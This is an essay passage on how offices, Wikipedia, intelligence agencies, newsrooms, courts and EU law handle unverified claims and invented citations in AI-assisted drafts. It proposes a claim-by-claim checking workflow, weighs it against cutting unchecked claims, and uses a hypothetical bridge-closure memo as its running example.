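The audits may also miss such cases. Zhao and colleagues treated a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so an invented article with 43 citations could well have passed.

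### Does a citation make a doubtful claim look checked?

The main objection to citation tools is that most readers will see the link, assume somebody has read the source, and believe the claim more firmly than they would without the link. On this view, adding citations to an unchecked draft can mislead readers as much as deleting its "[unverified]" markers.

There is decent evidence that researchers, at least, often don't open sources. Tay cites an older estimate that only about 20% of scientists who cite a paper have read it. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference data without checking it, and 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Checking sources is part of their job, so readers of an office memo may well do it less. But none of these figures comes from observing what people open, and none measures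 how much more readers believe a claim because it has a link.

Readers can't tell whether an answer's citations support its claims by how useful the answer seems. Liu, Zhang and Liang found that when people rated answers as more useful, the citations in them tended to support the claims less often, with a correlation of −0.96. They suggest that assistants that copied closely from their sources made statements that were easy to support but often didn't address the question.

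Defenders of citations reply that a link at least makes checking possible, and several caught errors support them. Opposing lawyers exposed the invented articles in Hancock's declaration by looking them up. Williamson noticed a citation crediting him with a paper he hadn't written. Naddaf and Quill recount that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a garbled reference to one of his preprints in a dental journal because Google Scholar notified him of the citation. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT's suggested references "were all independently reviewed and verified". That review missed the error, but the citation allowed an outsider to catch it, which a sentence with no source would not have done.

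One person can also check a source for everyone else. One journal editor told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in a month because of fake references. The company behind *Nature*'s screening says its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work, which would mean that publishers catch many problems before publication. But Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of the invented references in biology preprints remained in the published article. Both findings can be true, because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that were later published, which leaves out any that journals rejected.

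The reply is therefore convincing for texts with motivated outside readers, such as court filings and journal articles. It is much weaker for the bridge note, which nobody outside the department will see. The director has no reason to open two links that appear to agree on £40 million, so the citations probably make the false figure more believable to a reader like that. The official might spend a minute on the citations, which are the quickest way to learn that the figure came from a residents' forum.

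## Who may remove a marker, and on what evidence?

Most rules in use allow a marker to be removed once someone has checked the claim. They differ on who may remove it and what that person has to write down. Wikipedia lets almost anyone remove a tag. US intelligence agencies are supposed to explain why a judgment changed, while courts and the European Union mainly want someone to take responsibility for the whole text. Under most of these rules, a later reader can't tell which claims someone checked.

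### Wikipedia's tags

The English Wikipedia has "citation needed" tags on more than half a million pages. According to Wikipedia's help page on maintenance template removal, any editor without a conflict of interest may remove a tag once someone has fixed the problem, but editors who don't understand the problem should leave the tag alone. An editor who removes a tag should also explain why in an edit summary, a short note that stays in the page's history. For a "citation needed" tag, the evidence is usually the new citation, which every reader can see.

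Sometimes an editor should change the tag instead of deleting it. If someone adds one weak source to an article that had none, the editor should replace the "unreferenced" tag with a request for better sources. After reading the residents' forum, the official with the bridge note could likewise change "[unverified]" to "[forum post only]".

Wikipedia's tags don't expire, and editors have not agreed that age alone justifies removing one. The help page comes fairly close to allowing this, since it lets editors treat a long silence as a sign that a problem isn't worth fixing. Second Life Wiki's *Citation needed* notes that some tags stay for months or years. Other tags are stale. Chinese Wikipedia's page on tagging pages for problems explains that people often fix a problem but forget to remove the tag, and that newcomers sometimes think they must wait for someone in authority to remove it.

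Copies of an article don't always keep its tags. A tag is code that calls a template, so it displays properly on another wiki only if that wiki has the same template. In one copy of the help page, bare names such as "Template:Refimprove" appear where Wikipedia would show a warning box. Printed versions may leave tags out on purpose. finiki's *Exclude in print* describes a feature, now broken, for omitting maintenance messages from books and PDFs because offline readers can't fix the problem, though they can still believe the claim. A copy that keeps the tag won't change when someone later adds a source on Wikipedia.

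### Intelligence reports

The September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require regular evaluation of how well US intelligence reports express uncertainty (National Intelligence University, 2024, written in 2019). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the rules.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), gives likelihood words fixed ranges. "Probably" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, so an analyst who replaces one with the other changes the estimate, even if the edit was meant to improve the style. If a major judgment differs from the one in an earlier published report, the new report should say so and explain what information or reasoning led to the change. This rule is sensible, but it covers only differences between published reports. An analyst who changes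 a hedge between drafts doesn't have to explain it, and the hedge in the bridge note changed during drafting.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers sources, and several of its rules would have helped with the bridge note:

- Analysts should cite the most original suitable source, so the budget paper would have had to cite the forum post for its £40 million.
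- If an analyst substantially changes an intelligence source's own description of its quality, the report must indicate this and give a reason.
- An agency that relies on something short-lived, such as a phone call, must keep a record of it for at least a year.
- A report that goes out in a crisis without full sourcing must come out again with it within 30 days.

Agencies remove the sourcing from reports before releasing them to the public, but they keep the full version on file. Neither directive tells them to delete words such as "probably" as well, but the Iraq white paper left out "we judge".

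A newer standard, signed in December 2024, covers how analysts cite AI-generated material. It also calls for agencies to limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to Federal News Network.

### Newsrooms and courts

Magazines with a checking department, such as *The New Yorker*, come closest to checking every claim. A checker who didn't write the article goes through it fact by fact, reads the writer's notes and calls the people concerned. Most newspapers can't afford this and rely on the reporter and an editor.

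Separate checkers can also fail. *Der Spiegel* had a large fact-checking department when it admitted in 2018 that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people and scenes in many articles. A colleague, Juan Moreno, exposed him by going back to people Relotius claimed to have met. A checker who uses only the writer's material can confirm that the article matches the notes, but not that the notes are true. Similarly, an official who asks the model whether its draft is correct hasn't checked the draft.

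In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer who signs a filing to have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. The lawyer may include a factual claim that doesn't yet have evidence, but must specifically mark it as one that further investigation will probably support.

Some judges have added rules for AI. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a human had checked its output against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar certificate that year but dropped the idea in 2024. When Judge Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration, she suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the result.

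A certificate identifies someone the judge can punish, so lawyers have a good reason to look up their citations. But one signature covers every citation in the brief, and it looks the same whether the lawyer opened all of them or none.

### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, organizations that use AI to write or alter text and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. Pearl Cohen's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* explains that disclosure is not required if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization "holds editorial responsibility for the publication".

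This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A law that took effect a week earlier postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that it left Article 50 almost untouched. The one delay gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in generated content. Breaking Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

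Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 and later confirmed, together with an EU advisory body called the AI Board, that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories promise to have a policy for review before publication and to name who holds editorial responsibility. According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), media companies may rely on their existing procedures. A newspaper without separate checkers can therefore use the same exemption as a magazine that has them.

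The other document is a set of non-binding guidelines. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption, once every translation was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

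"Reviewed" may not mean that someone checked each claim. In its summary of the guidelines, Stephenson Harwood describes the standard as substantive review, more than a cursory check, which should rule out skimming the page and clicking "approve". A review that missed a page of invented references would also be hard to call substantive. But neither the exemption's wording nor this summary mentions looking up every claim, and an editor could spend an hour on balance, tone and legal risk without checking the date of a bridge closure.

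Readers can't tell from the label whether anyone has checked the text either. Someone may have carefully checked a labeled text, while an unlabeled one may be a person's own work or a model's draft that an editor read for tone. People who get used to seeing labels may trust unlabeled text more than they should, as in the headline experiments. Hildenbrand (2026) made a similar complaint on the Linux developers' mailing list about the tag that discloses AI help with code. He wrote that when the tag is there, he is "clueless *how*" the author used a model, and when it is missing, he doesn't know whether they used one at all.

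Stephenson Harwood reports that, under the guidelines, a material change by AI after sign-off cancels the exemption. That rule would be worth copying anywhere. Suppose the official's department were in an EU country and published the bridge note on its website. If she reviewed the text and a model then shortened "may have caused" to "caused", the department would need to review the note again or label it. The internal version wouldn't need a label because nobody publishes it.

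### A workflow for the bridge note

A small office could combine the best parts of these rules:

1. List every factual claim in the draft as "not checked", whether or not the model hedged it. The hedges help decide which claims to check first.
2. Keep the draft out of shared folders, and don't send it, until each claim on the list has an outcome: confirmed, corrected, cut, or kept with a visible marker.
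3. For each outcome, record who decided it, what evidence they saw and which words it covers.
4. After every rewrite or summary, compare the new version with the approved one, claim by claim.
5. Date each check, and set a date to repeat it if the fact could change.

Anyone could confirm a claim, as on Wikipedia, if they have seen the evidence, will sign their name to the confirmation, and have no stake in the answer. A model can do much of the searching and quote the sentence it found. But models often cite pages that don't support their claims, so a person should read the quoted sentence before confirming anything important.

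Given a list of the three open claims, the official would probably have asked the county's engineer about all of them, not only the date. The engineer would have confirmed the date, explained that a bearing had cracked and given the cost as £14 million. The call would have taken a few minutes longer, and the note would have contained three correct claims.

If the engineer doesn't know the cost, the official can cut the claim or write, "A residents' forum post puts repairs at £40 million; the county has not confirmed this." When the model later produces a summary that gives cable corrosion as the cause, the fourth step should catch the error, because the approved version gives a bearing as the cause.

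The second step matters because the £40 million figure reached the budget paper through the shared folder, so a block that applies only when someone clicks "send" would have come too late. In an office where assistants search the files, saving a draft to a shared folder in effect publishes it.

A block should also check the list and hold the note if any claim lacks a recorded outcome, even if the claim's tag is gone. Searching for square brackets isn't enough, because anyone can delete them. Urgent notes need an exception. The office could release them with their markers showing and set a deadline for finishing the checks, much as the intelligence agencies do.

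The workflow would still miss some errors. If the person or program that makes the list overlooks a claim, nobody will check it. A list of what the draft contains also won't show that the model failed to open the engineering report.

### How much evidence each step has

Nobody appears to have tested the whole workflow in an office. The support for its parts varies a good deal.

| Step | Reason to think it helps | What is still unknown |
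|---|---|---|
| List every claim | Models leave many false claims unmarked | Whether people keep doing it |
| Block release | Two US judges' draft orders went out before the usual citation check | Whether people respond by checking claims or by cutting them |
| Record the evidence | A second person can repeat the check | Whether it reduces errors |
| Compare rewrites | Models drop markers even when told to keep them | How many losses an office would catch |
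| Date the checks | Stored notes go out of date | Whether later readers use the date |

The evidence is strongest for the need for the fourth step. Some evidence also suggests that a program could help with it. The model that Belem and colleagues used as a judge caught most of the deliberately inflated rewrites, though a person would have to sort out some false alarms.

In Kwon's test of outdated notes, a stored date made little difference to the model, so the evidence for storing dates is weaker than one might expect. A date is probably more useful to a person deciding whether to ring the engineer again.

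The second and third steps are only reasonable. The court cases show what happens without a block, but not how well one works.

### What the checking costs

Checking takes time that the model was supposed to save. If each claim takes five minutes, a note with 30 claims takes two and a half hours. Wikipedia's volunteers have the same problem on a larger scale. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, one says that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about text from language models. An office could save time by first checking the claims that a decision depends on and leaving the others marked, but it would then have to accept some visible markers in finished documents.

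Readers get used to markers that appear everywhere. Intelligence reports often rate the analyst's confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low, and the National Intelligence University found what looked like "a default to 'moderate' for most products". Analysts and agencies also used the levels inconsistently, which confused the officials who read the reports. A marker that people add out of habit doesn't help anyone decide what to check. So the list in the first step should stay with the people working on the draft, and the finished note should mark only the claims that are still open.

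Checkers may also confirm claims without reading them. In the earlier example of a 1,000-claim draft, the model marked 195 claims, of which 60 were false. If checkers confirm 30% of the marked claims this way, about 18 false claims will change from "unverified" to "confirmed". Readers of those claims would be worse off than if the office had never introduced the workflow.

Spot checks take little effort and can catch claims that were confirmed without being checked. Suppose a manager picks ten confirmed claims at random, repeats the checks, and can always tell when nobody did the first one. If 30% of confirmed claims were never checked, the chance of finding none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only 5% were never checked, the chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Ten repeat checks will almost certainly expose a habit of careless sign-off, but will usually miss an occasional lapse. The manager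 can repeat a check only if the record gives specific evidence, such as "county engineer, by phone, 12 November, date only" rather than "checked online".

### The case for cutting unchecked claims

An office could avoid most of these problems by deleting every unchecked claim, because there would then be no markers for editors to lose or readers to interpret.

Wikipedia has moved partly in this direction. It has long told editors to remove unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately instead of tagging them. In March 2026, its editors adopted a guideline that bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, with exceptions such as suggested refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

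Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content says that if an editor has a history of using AI, others may, under certain conditions, undo a series of that person's edits without reviewing them. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check all of it and its sources. This moves the work of checking to the person who wants to keep the text, which seems fair when a model can write a page in seconds and a volunteer needs an afternoon to check it.

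An invented reference also counts against the claim it is cited for. Editors who find one should remove both the reference and the claim, according to Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*. Alaska's education department instead kept its claim about phones and grades and looked for another source.

Supporters of cutting also point out that a tag can become an excuse for not checking. Wikipedia's essay on citation needed templates tells editors not to tag their own unsourced claims just to save them from removal, because the tag only shows that they knew the claim needed checking. An official does much the same by leaving "[unverified]" in a finished note when a phone call would have settled the matter.

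The case for cutting a claim is stronger the more harm it would do if false. In the example, 135 of the 195 marked claims are true and 60 are false. If nobody can check them and the only alternative is to print them without markers, cutting them all is better when a false claim does more than 2.25 times (135/60) as much harm as a true one does good. That will often be so in a court filing or a medical leaflet. For the unmarked claims, of which 765 are true and 40 are false, the threshold is about 19 times, so cutting them is much harder to justify.

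Checking is usually better than cutting if there is time for it. Someone who checks all 195 claims can keep the 135 true ones and correct some of the rest, instead of losing them all. On these figures, if the checks are accurate, checking is worthwhile as long as the effort of each check is less than about 69% of the value of a true claim.

Cutting claims also changes what a document covers. Dates and names are easy to look up, but causes and costs take longer, so a strict rule would leave the director with a bridge note that gives the day of the closure and little else. The director might then guess the cause, or ask a model, which could produce the cable corrosion claim again. If the official does cut a claim, she should at least record that she did and why.

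She could also replace the claim with a statement of what is still unconfirmed: "The county has not confirmed why the bridge closed or what repairs will cost." She can check that sentence with one call, and it doesn't mention corrosion or £40 million, so a later rewrite can't present either as fact.
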